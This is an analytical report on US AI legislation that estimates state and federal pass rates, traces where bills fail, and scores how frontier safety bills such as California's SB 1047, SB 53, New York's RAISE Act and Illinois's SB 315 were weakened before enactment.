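Companion chatbots were the busiest topic of 2026. Brennen counted 14 laws from more than 100 bills by July, six of them in states where Democrats controlled the legislature and governorship and eight in states where Republicans did. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) describes two more that California added in September. In 2025, four of eight or nine chatbot bills became law, so the passage rate fell by about three-quarters in 2026 while the number of laws quadrupled. When a topic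 becomes popular, legislators in many states copy the first successful bills, and most of the copies fail. The passage rate is therefore the better guide to a single bill's chances, while the number of laws is more useful for judging whether any state will act.

MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws among the 144 AI laws passed in 2025, but it doesn't publish the number of deepfake bills, so their exact pass rate can't be calculated. If they had passed at the average rate of 12 percent, there would have been about 560 of them, nearly half of all AI bills that year. That seems too many, given how many other subjects the bills covered, so deepfake bills probably pass more often than average. Companies also have less reason to fight them, since few of them bind companies.

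**Health insurance.** Brennen found at least six new laws by July 2026 that restrict how health insurers use AI, in Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic ones such as Washington, but did not report how many such bills were introduced. The closest substitute is the health care row for 2025, though none of its four laws is mainly about insurers. Three limit how doctors or therapists use AI, and the fourth, in California, stops AI developers from passing their systems off as licensed professionals.

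**High-risk decisions.** Broad bills on automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing have the worst record. Gluck and colleagues found that 19 such bills never moved past introduction in 2025 and five got beyond one chamber. No new standalone framework became law. With no successes in 24 attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 12 percent. Colorado enacted such a framework in 2024, so the rate over a longer period is above zero, but Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protections against algorithmic discrimination.

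### Where failed bills stop

No tracker reports how each of a year's failed AI bills died. Gluck and colleagues tracked about 160 bills in 2025 that put obligations on industry, and the lists in their report allow a rough reconstruction of what happened to those bills. They counted 20 as enacted and named 13 others that passed at least one chamber. Newsom later vetoed three of the 20, and Virginia's governor had already vetoed one of the 13.

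| Furthest point reached in 2025 | Bills | Share of all 160 | Share of the 143 that did not become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chamber passed it | 127 | 79% | 89% |
| Passed a chamber but did not reach the governor | 12 | 8% | 8% |
| Vetoed | 4 | 3% | 3% |
| Became law | 17 | 11% | |

The researchers named only the 13 bills they thought important enough, so they may have left out others that passed a chamber. If they did, the figure of 127 is slightly too high, but the error would have to be much larger to change the finding that committees are the main obstacle.

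These counts also give measured values for the chain of conditional probabilities. Of the 160 bills, 33 (21 percent) passed a chamber. Of those, 21 (64 percent) reached a governor, and 17 of the 21 (81 percent) became law. Multiplying the three percentages gives the 11 percent in the table. A company-facing bill that has passed one chamber therefore has roughly an even chance of becoming law (17 of 33), about five times its chance when it was filed.

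California's record is similar, though its bills reach the governor more often. The legislature considered 48 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). Thirty-seven of them, or 77 percent, did not reach the governor that year, and he vetoed three of the other 11. Adding the unions' nine bills from 2026 gives five vetoes in 20 bills, but those nine are not a random sample because they come from a list of bills that unions had to fight for.

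The only published figure for AI bills that die without committee action covers high-risk bills, of which 19 of 24 (79 percent) never moved past introduction. For AI bills in general, nobody has separated those that got no hearing from those that a committee heard and then dropped. That share could be estimated by checking the official histories of a random sample of failed bills, which would take perhaps a day for a hundred bills. If the last entry is the referral to committee, the bill got no further attention.

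At least 12 of the 160 bills had passed only one chamber by the end of 2025. Most were from New York and California, where the term continued into 2026, so some were still pending.

**Disagreement between the chambers.** No tracker separately counts bills that die this way, and a bill's official history often doesn't show whether disagreement was the cause. The cause is clear if the chambers pass different texts and never reconcile them. More often, one chamber passes a bill and the other doesn't vote on it, as happened to Connecticut's SB 2. The history looks the same whether the second chamber objected to the text, ran out of time or expected a veto.

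Nearly every bill that stalls dies formally when the session or term ends, including bills that a committee never took up. Counting the end of the session as a separate cause makes sense only for bills that were still moving, such as those on a calendar awaiting a final vote. No tracker publishes how many bills were in that position.

Vetoes are the best-documented way that AI bills fail, because governors usually explain them in writing. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited how employers use AI in decisions about workers, because of its "overly broad restrictions". He vetoed SB 11, on digital copies of real people, because he doubted that the warnings it required would deter anyone. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred some companion chatbots for minors, because he thought adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. Jenner & Block's *California Continues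 to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* quotes all three explanations.

### The veto of Virginia's HB 2094

HB 2094 came closer to becoming law than any other broad bill on high-risk AI in 2025. It would have required companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending, to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Gluck and colleagues note that the state's attorney general would have enforced it, with power to demand documents before bringing a case.

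Both chambers passed it in February 2025. Democrats held 51 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of the 40 in the Senate. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March, arguing that its rigid framework would burden startups and small firms and that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. The veto was final because Democrats lacked the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override it.

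Opponents of bills like HB 2094 compared them to the European Union's AI Act, which they saw as a threat to innovation. Civil society groups replied that HB 2094 was much narrower and differed greatly in substance, despite sharing definitions with the Act. Their point about the text was fair, but it made little difference to the outcome. Youngkin was trying to reduce regulation generally, and four months later he launched a pilot project that used AI agents to do so.

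HB 2094 was less likely to become law than the average bill on a governor's desk, which had about an 81 percent chance. That average comes mostly from bills whose supporters had the governor's party on their side or had already negotiated with the governor's office, and HB 2094 had neither advantage. It passed with narrow Democratic majorities, which was no evidence that a Republican governor would sign it.

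The 2025 session was the last of Virginia's two-year term, so supporters had to introduce a new bill. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, became governor in January 2026. Virginia has since enacted a law on independent verification of AI systems, which WilmerHale groups with those of Connecticut and California, but it is a different kind of rule from HB 2094. Brennen's account of the national collapse in discrimination bills suggests that the veto was only one obstacle to HB 2094's approach.

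### Bills that come back

Several proposals counted as failures in the 2025 figures later became law. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 and signed a different version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The new law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing workers. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker can ask what data went into the decision. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected to broad and undefined terms, much as Newsom had the year before. But the politics had changed as well as the text. Johnson reports that unions had told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that his decisions on their AI bills would affect their support.

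The other two vetoed bills have looser successors. In place of AB 1064's ban on some chatbots for minors, SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, and it lets children who are harmed sue. Tobey and colleagues also describe SB 1111, which the legislature passed in 2026 to bring digital replicas under existing impersonation laws. It partly overlaps with SB 11 but relies on liability instead of warnings. Between one and three of the vetoed proposals therefore became law within a year, depending on how closely a successor must match the original.

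Other bills carried over into the second year of the term under the same number. AB 1405 and SB 813, California's two bills on independent audits, each passed one chamber in 2025 and then stalled, but both became law in 2026. Counting them raises the success rate of the 160 company-facing bills from 10.6 to 11.9 percent, and other bills in the group may also have become law later. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) noted in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, at the end of the 2025 session, that legislators were holding several bills for the following year.

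Twenty-one states did not carry bills over from 2025 to 2026. In those states, a legislator who wanted to revive a bill that died in 2025 had to file it again under a new number, so trackers count one idea as two bills, much as they do with companion bills. If the second bill also fails, the idea counts as two failures, which lowers the measured pass rate.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose that each attempt has a 12 percent chance and that the sponsor files the bill in three successive years. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

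1 − (1 − 0.12)³ = 0.32

or 32 percent. They are not independent, because the opponents who stopped a bill once are usually still there. Suppose instead that half of all ideas have no chance in their state and the other half have a 24 percent chance each year. The average for a single attempt is still 12 percent, but the chance of success within three years is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.76³), or 28 percent. The more that success depends on fixed features of a state, the less repetition helps.

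Both figures assume that the sponsor keeps trying, and no tracker records how often sponsors do. They also count any later version that passes as a success, even if legislators have removed most of its duties. With those limits, a bill with a 12 percent chance of passing this year can have a more than 25 percent chance of passing in some version by the end of the third year, so the estimate depends as much on the deadline as on the choice of tracker.

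## What is cut from broad and frontier safety bills before they pass

A bill that passes on the second or third attempt can impose far fewer duties than the version that failed. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in nine states made at least a dozen frontier safety proposals. Three became full frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois, and all three mainly require disclosure. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, a kind of rule that no state has enacted.

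### Which bills belong in the class

A frontier safety bill requires frontier developers to assess, disclose or limit severe risks. The best starting list is IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which marks bills aimed at foundation models, the broad category that includes frontier models. The table below lists the marked bills that deal with severe risks, with companion bills merged. It also includes SB 1047, which predates the tracker's coverage, and the Illinois bill that became law after the tracker's 3 March edition.

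| Proposal | Year | Furthest stage confirmed | Outcome by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Passed both chambers | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (A 6453, S 6953) | 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Law, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (successor to SB 3312 and HB 4799) | 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Law |
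| Connecticut, frontier part of a wider AI bill | 2026 | Enacted | Law, with whistleblower protection only |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 | Cleared a House committee | Died with the session |
| Illinois SB 3261 and HB 4705 | 2026 | In committee | Not enacted |
| Illinois HB 3506 | 2025 | Introduced | Not enacted |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | 2025–26 | Introduced | Not enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | 2025 | Introduced | Not enacted |
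| Nebraska LB 1083 | 2026 | Introduced | Not enacted |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | 2026 | Introduced | Not enacted |

Three of the 12 proposals became full laws, a rate of 25 percent. Counting Connecticut as a success raises the rate to 33 percent. Counting every bill number separately gives 16 filings and lowers it to 19 percent. The Wilson interval for 3 of 12 runs from 9 to 53 percent, which includes the 11 percent rate for company-facing bills in general, so the evidence that frontier bills do better is weak.

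Some exclusions are debatable. Vermont's H 341 and New York's A 768 both combine rules for foundation models with rules on automated decisions. Virginia's HB 713 has only one of the 12 kinds of duty that IAPP tracks. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it publishes a safety protocol, but would not require it to publish one. Counting all four as failures would also bring the rate to 19 percent.

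The list probably misses some failures. IAPP's tracker shows signed laws and bills that were still alive in March 2026, so most bills that died in 2024 or 2025 are absent. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart for 2025 implies six or seven bills on frontier and foundation models, and the table has five from the same period. Two missing failures would lower the rate to 21 percent. The total is unlikely to be far off, though, because MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes AI safety bills as only a handful each session. (A map caption in that article names New Jersey as a state with such a law, but the article's own text supports only California, New York and Illinois.)

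A tracker could easily miss the Illinois law's success. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The safety proposal was in another bill, SB 3312, filed in February 2026. The Senate extended that bill's committee deadline three times, according to the official history in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). On 21 May senators replaced the whole text of SB 315 with a safety bill and passed it. The next day SB 3312 went back to the Assignments Committee. A tracker that follows bill numbers would record SB 3312 as a failure and might not list SB 315 as an AI bill.

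All three full laws come from states where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship. Eight of the 12 proposals came from such states, so 38 percent of their proposals became full laws. The three proposals in Republican-led Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee all failed.

### A way to measure weakening

Weakening is the removal or narrowing of a bill's duties, coverage or penalties between introduction and enactment. To measure it, a forecaster lists everything in the starting text that binds someone: each duty, the threshold that decides who must comply, the penalties and the enforcer. Each item then gets a mark according to whether the final text kept it, narrowed it or removed it. A simple score combines the marks:

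weakening = (R + N/2) / (K + N + R)

K, N and R are the numbers of items kept, narrowed and removed. A score of 0 means every item survived intact, and 1 means none did. New duties go on a separate list, because adding a reporting requirement does not make up for deleting a ban.

Every item counts equally toward the score, although a ban on dangerous releases matters much more than a signature on a compliance statement. Splitting one duty into two also changes the score. It is therefore useful for comparing bills that one person has marked in the same way, and small differences mean little. Readers can give larger weights to the duties they think matter more, as long as they choose the weights before looking at the final text.

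To measure what was cut from a bill, it makes more sense to start from the broadest version the sponsor put forward, or from the failed bill it replaces, than from the introduced text. Senator Scott Wiener added SB 53's main transparency duties in July 2025, after he had introduced the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Comparing the introduced text with the law would therefore show a bill that grew stronger, and would miss the cuts legislators made between July and September. For SB 315, the comparison would be with a loan statute.

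### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so comparing them shows what he gave up to get a signature. The SB 1047 column below mainly follows the bill text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The SB 53 column follows *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's last amended text.

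| Item | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some large modified versions | Main duties only for developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Narrowed |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Kept |
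| Risk assessment before release | Test, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish a summary of the assessments the company's own plan calls for | Narrowed |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | No rule | Removed |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule | Removed |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required before training | No rule | Removed |
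| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Only disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Removed |
| Compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Every year | No rule | Removed |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | No rule | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Narrowed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | Narrowed |
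| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Kept |

Of the 12 items, two survived intact, four were narrowed and six were dropped, for a weakening score of 0.67. Most of the dropped items were rules for how companies must behave. SB 1047 set a standard of reasonable care, which a court could have applied to a company's conduct. SB 53 requires developers to explain, in the committee's words, "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", but sets no standard for the precautions themselves.

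SB 53 contains some provisions that SB 1047 lacked. It lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The committee analysis lists 13 ways legislators narrowed SB 53 after the committee first approved it. They dropped independent audits, which would have started only in 2030. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. In its place, they put an annual report to the legislature.

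Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, the maximum penalty therefore fell from 10 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent. Marking the penalty only as "narrowed" would hide this fiftyfold reduction, so the amounts are worth recording alongside the marks.

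Legislators cut some duties from SB 1047 before it reached the governor. The spring 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have created a state agency called the Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An early version also covered models below the compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as those above it, while the final text covered only models that were expensive to train.

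Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on size and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that fixing the problem named in a veto message is either necessary or enough to get a later bill signed.

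### The RAISE Act after passage

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on some high-risk releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to IAPP. For about three months the stricter text was formally law, although the legislature and the governor had already agreed to replace it. Conditional signing is an established practice in New York, so a bill's content may still change after the governor signs it.

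*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares versions of the act and of other frontier bills. The table uses its findings.

| Item | Earlier RAISE text | Law after the March 2026 amendment | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and of some cheaper models "distilled" from larger ones | Main duties for developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Narrowed |
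| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Kept |
| High-risk releases | Forbidden | No rule | Removed |
| Independent audit | Required | Only disclosure of whether the developer used one | Removed |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Kept |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | At least 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Kept, and widened |
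| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Kept |

The score is 0.44, lower than for the two California bills, mainly because RAISE never contained some of the duties in SB 1047, such as the shutdown requirement. The cuts came at different stages. The release ban was still in the bill the legislature passed, while the whistleblower protections were in the initial version. Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that the state requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough. CSIS and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both compare the laws provision by provision and find no mandatory audit in New York's final text.

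The amendment also brought some gains for safety advocates by lowering the casualty threshold and adding loss of control to the listed risks. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards California's terms once California had settled on a version that its governor would sign.

### Broader bills in Texas and Connecticut

Broader AI bills have had even more cut. Texas legislators limited many of the original private-sector duties in HB 149 (TRAIGA) to public bodies, as MultiState explains. Connecticut's 2026 law was similarly reduced, if measured against the duties California and New York had already enacted.

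| Law | Duties on companies that remain | Duties on companies that are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Some broad transparency duties on businesses that use AI, and bans on certain uses | Many duties that now bind only public bodies |
| Connecticut's frontier provision (2026) | Protection for whistleblowers who work for frontier developers | Risk assessments, incident reports and audits |

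IAPP's tracker, a rough guide to what laws contain, records only two of its 12 kinds of duty in TRAIGA's final text, compared with eight in the broad law that Colorado enacted in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) lists some of what remains, including a ban on collecting biometric identifiers without consent and limits on using AI to make sexual material involving children. The bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, defends this approach, arguing that legislators should ban specific things they don't want AI to do instead of regulating what it might do in theory. His argument works best for harms that people already recognise. Frontier bills deal with harms that have not yet happened on the scale they describe, so a list of known abuses can't replace them.

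Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025 shows that concessions can fail to save a bill. Its supporters pared back a broad proposal on high-risk AI, and the Senate passed it. The House never took it up, because the governor had threatened a veto. According to LexBlog, the same thing had happened the year before. The 2026 bill that finally passed covered chatbots, employment and the labelling of AI-generated content as well as frontier models. Brennen found that its frontier part contained only whistleblower protection. A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that Connecticut would "pass an AI bill" within two years would have been right, but almost none of that bill concerned severe risks.

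### Whether cuts help a bill pass

IAPP's tracker lists six proposals with four or five kinds of duty, and none of them became law. It lists five with only three kinds, and four of those led to a law of some sort. This pattern seems to suggest that sponsors can get a bill passed by removing duties, but it does not prove it.

Comparing enacted laws with pending bills in the tracker is misleading, because legislators have already cut the enacted ones. SB 53 had more duties in July 2025 than in the version that IAPP lists. The Illinois law would now have four kinds of duty, since legislators added audits to a bill that started with three. The bills with more duties also include those from Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, where the White House was pressing Republicans to leave AI rules to the federal government.

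Utah's HB 286 failed even though its duties were fairly light. It required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, along with summaries of their risk assessments, but it did not include a release ban. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved it unanimously (Mintz, 2026). On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called it "an unfixable bill" in *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The bill had not passed when the session ended on 6 March. Cutting a bill's duties does not address the concerns of opponents who object to any state law on the subject.

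California's SB 53 dropped most of the duties that had provoked opposition to SB 1047, and Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate, supported the new bill. The committee analysis still lists two industry groups as opposed and three more as opposed unless legislators amended it further, though some may not have had time to react to the latest changes. The governor signed the bill despite this opposition, so the cuts probably mattered most for their effect on him and on the largest developers.

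Cuts seem to help a bill become law when the person who can block it objects to particular duties. They do little when that person objects to state regulation as such or has a concern the cuts don't address. Only four bills reached a governor more or less whole, and one of those was vetoed, which is too small a sample to estimate the size of the effect. For a new bill, a forecaster should first find out who can stop it and what that person has asked for.

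### Whether disclosure is worth much on its own

Critics argue that the cuts removed the substance of the final laws. A company must publish a safety plan and follow it, but it writes the plan itself and can change it later if it publishes the new version with a justification. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little, since the company can be penalized for breaking a promise but usually not for omitting one. CSIS concludes that state bills have moved from substantive obligations towards narrower disclosure requirements.

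CSIS uses Anthropic's Mythos model to illustrate what is missing. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it only to a limited group of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another developer could have chosen differently. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed would both have given the state a legal basis to object to a sufficiently dangerous release.

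The plans may also be weak. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, rated companies' published risk management, and the best scored 34 percent. These ratings show how low a company could set its own standard. They don't show that legal duties have failed, because the plans were still mostly voluntary.

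Coverage is also narrow. CSIS counted three models from two developers that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in a May 2026 database. The true number is probably higher, since companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use.

Supporters of disclosure think it is the part most worth keeping. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of tests could soon be obsolete, but companies required to publish and follow a current plan can update it as their models change. Brookings adds that yearly plan updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports give the state a continuous view of what companies are doing. Brookings goes too far in calling this a duty of care, since SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement to take reasonable care. But SB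 53 still requires more than publication, because the attorney general can act against a company that doesn't follow its published plan.

Another argument for starting small is political. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. If states copy the basic duties first, they can add stricter ones once regulators have experience and companies have the necessary staff and procedures. Illinois is the first real test of this prediction.

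### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois took California's definitions and most of its duties, then added an annual independent audit. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must state whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

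Some other Illinois terms are stricter than California's. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine also says Illinois added an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates, but the September 2025 text of California's SB 53 already included both.

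Of the same 12 items in SB 1047, the Illinois law keeps four, narrows three and lacks five. Its weakening score is 0.54, compared with 0.67 for SB 53. The Illinois law therefore reversed about a fifth of the weakening within a year, which is evidence that a disclosure law can serve as a base for later additions.

How this happened matters for predicting whether it will happen again. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Dougherty. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards. The concern is reasonable because few firms have the expertise yet, but it partly supports the delay until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods.

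Illinois did not bring back the duties that would directly limit what companies may build or release. Its auditors check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous. An audit under the vetoed SB 1047 would have been a stronger check, because it would have covered similar procedures and also examined whether the company had taken reasonable care.

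After California enacted SB 53, New York cut its own law back to roughly the same level, Connecticut enacted much less, and Illinois went further. A forecaster who treated California's law as either the minimum or the maximum that other states would enact would have been wrong.

All three states let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as its own. This prevents developers from using a weaker federal standard to avoid the audits, though Congress could still override the state law.

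### Rates for single duties

Bills lose some duties much more often than others, so a forecast should name the duty it is about. For each duty, the table counts the bills that reached a governor and contained that duty at some stage, even if it was later cut.

| Duty | Bills that once contained it | Laws that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | 4 | 3 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 | 3 |
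| Independent audit | 4 | 1 |
| Ban on releases that pose too much risk | 2 | 0 |
| Full shutdown capability | 1 | 0 |

Most rows cover four bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. The whistleblower row also includes Connecticut's law. These are far too few bills for precise rates, but duties to publish information have usually survived, while duties that would stop a company from doing something have not.

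For a bill that proposes a particular duty, the chance of getting it into law is

P(law with the duty) = P(frontier law) × P(duty survives | frontier law)

Based on the reference class, the chance of a frontier law is 0.25. All three full laws contained an audit requirement at some stage, and one kept it, so the chance of an audit requirement becoming law is about 0.25 × 0.33, or 8 percent. The only case for a release ban is the RAISE Act, which lost its ban after the governor signed the bill. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but without specific evidence about the governor and the largest developers, a forecaster has little reason to give a release ban a better chance than an audit requirement.

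## AI bills in the US Congress

Congress enacts a much smaller share of its proposals than most state legislatures do. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), 1.4 percent of the measures introduced became law. AI bills have passed at about the same rate as other federal bills over the past decade. No federal law yet requires frontier developers to assess or limit severe risks. The main AI law that binds private companies, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, deals with sexual images posted online.

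### The general rate

The table uses counts from *US Congress Legislature*, a page on the commercial bill tracker LegiScan. The last row only includes data up to mid-June 2026.

| Congress | Years | Measures introduced | Completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114th | 2015–16 | 12,073 | 326 | 2.7% |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 13,557 | 338 | 2.5% |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 16,601 | 344 | 2.1% |
| 117th | 2021–22 | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
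| 118th | 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th | 2025–26 | 16,767 | 101 | 0.6% |

The share of measures that became law roughly halved between the 114th and 118th Congresses, mainly because members introduced 60 percent more measures. The number of laws also fell, by 16 percent. The 119th Congress's rate of 0.6 percent will rise, because Congress passes many of its laws in its final weeks. President Biden signed more than a third of the 118th Congress's laws on or after 23 December 2024.

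LegiScan's totals include simple and concurrent resolutions, which never go to the president and can't become law. Joint resolutions usually go to the president and have the same force as bills. According to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), members introduced 6,128 measures between 3 January and 31 August 2026: 5,069 bills, 191 joint resolutions and 868 simple or concurrent resolutions (14 percent of the total). Removing the same share from the 118th Congress's measures would raise its rate from 1.4 to about 1.7 percent.

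Congress also enacted 34 public laws and two private laws, which apply to named people, in those eight months. LegiScan's 101 includes some of them, so the total for the 119th Congress by the end of August was between 101 and 137. The upper figure is half the number of laws the 118th Congress enacted in its full two years.

The official figures also show that bills often stall after passing one chamber. Between January and August, the House passed 291 of its own bills and the Senate passed 20 House bills. The Senate passed 77 of its own bills and the House passed 21 Senate bills. Dividing the 41 bills that cleared a second chamber by the 368 that cleared a first gives 11 percent. This isn't a conditional probability, because some of the 41 had left their first chamber in 2025 and many of the 368 could still pass in December. But the gap between the two counts is far too wide for timing alone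 to explain. Among the company-facing state bills of 2025, 64 percent of those that passed one chamber reached the governor. Passing the House is therefore much weaker evidence that a federal bill will become law than passing one chamber is for a state bill.

### How AI bills compare

The longest count of federal AI bills comes from *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PolicyCast, a dataset for testing whether language models can forecast policy. To check their records, the researchers scanned the official status files for the 114th to 119th Congresses. Of the 82,967 bills, 558 had AI-related titles, and 14 of those (2.5 percent) had become law.

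Across the same six Congresses, LegiScan lists 1,749 completed measures out of 82,967, or 2.1 percent. The rate for AI bills is 14 of 558, or 2.5 percent, with a Wilson interval of 1.5 to 4.2 percent, so these figures give no reason to think AI bills do better or worse than federal bills in general. Both rates are slightly too low because the 119th Congress hadn't finished.

A title search can count laws that are mostly about other subjects, because a large act can contain a smaller AI act with its own title. Some of the 14 may therefore be defense or spending laws in which AI is a minor subject. The search can also miss relevant laws, such as the Take It Down Act, whose full name mentions deepfakes but not artificial intelligence.

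The commonly quoted figures for 2024 alone are 221 AI bills proposed, the number in Stanford HAI's 2025 index, and four passed. That is a rate of 1.8 percent, close to the PolicyCast figure. The count of four is less reliable than the 221 because "passed" may mean passed by only one chamber. With so few bills passed, counting one more or one fewer changes the rate by almost half a percentage point.

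Most federal AI laws place requirements on the government. The table lists the main ones from 2018 to 2025, including provisions that Congress enacted as part of larger acts.

| Law | Year | How Congress enacted it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | 2018 | In the defense authorization | A temporary federal commission |
| National AI Initiative Act | 2020 | In the defense authorization | Federal research agencies |
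| AI in Government Act | 2020 | In a spending act | Federal agencies |
| IOGAN Act, on research into detecting fakes | 2020 | Alone | Federal science bodies |
| AI Training Act | 2022 | Alone | The White House budget office, which trains federal buyers |
| Advancing American AI Act | 2022 | In the defense authorization | Federal agencies |
| Take It Down Act | 2025 | Alone | Online platforms, and people who post the images |
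| Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act | 2025 | In the defense authorization | US investors in certain Chinese technology |

Two of the eight bind private parties. The investment law restricts or requires notice of American investments in sensitive Chinese technologies, including some AI. It does not require developers to make their systems safe. Agencies must write detailed rules before investors have to comply with all of it.

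Over a decade, members of Congress introduced at least 558 AI bills, and Congress enacted perhaps two AI mandates on the private sector. That is well under 1 percent, but the 558, like the state totals, include many bills that proposed no such mandate. The REAL Act, for example, would require federal officials to disclose their use of AI-generated content, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the federal bills that proposed private-sector mandates.

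### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and the criminal provisions took effect immediately.

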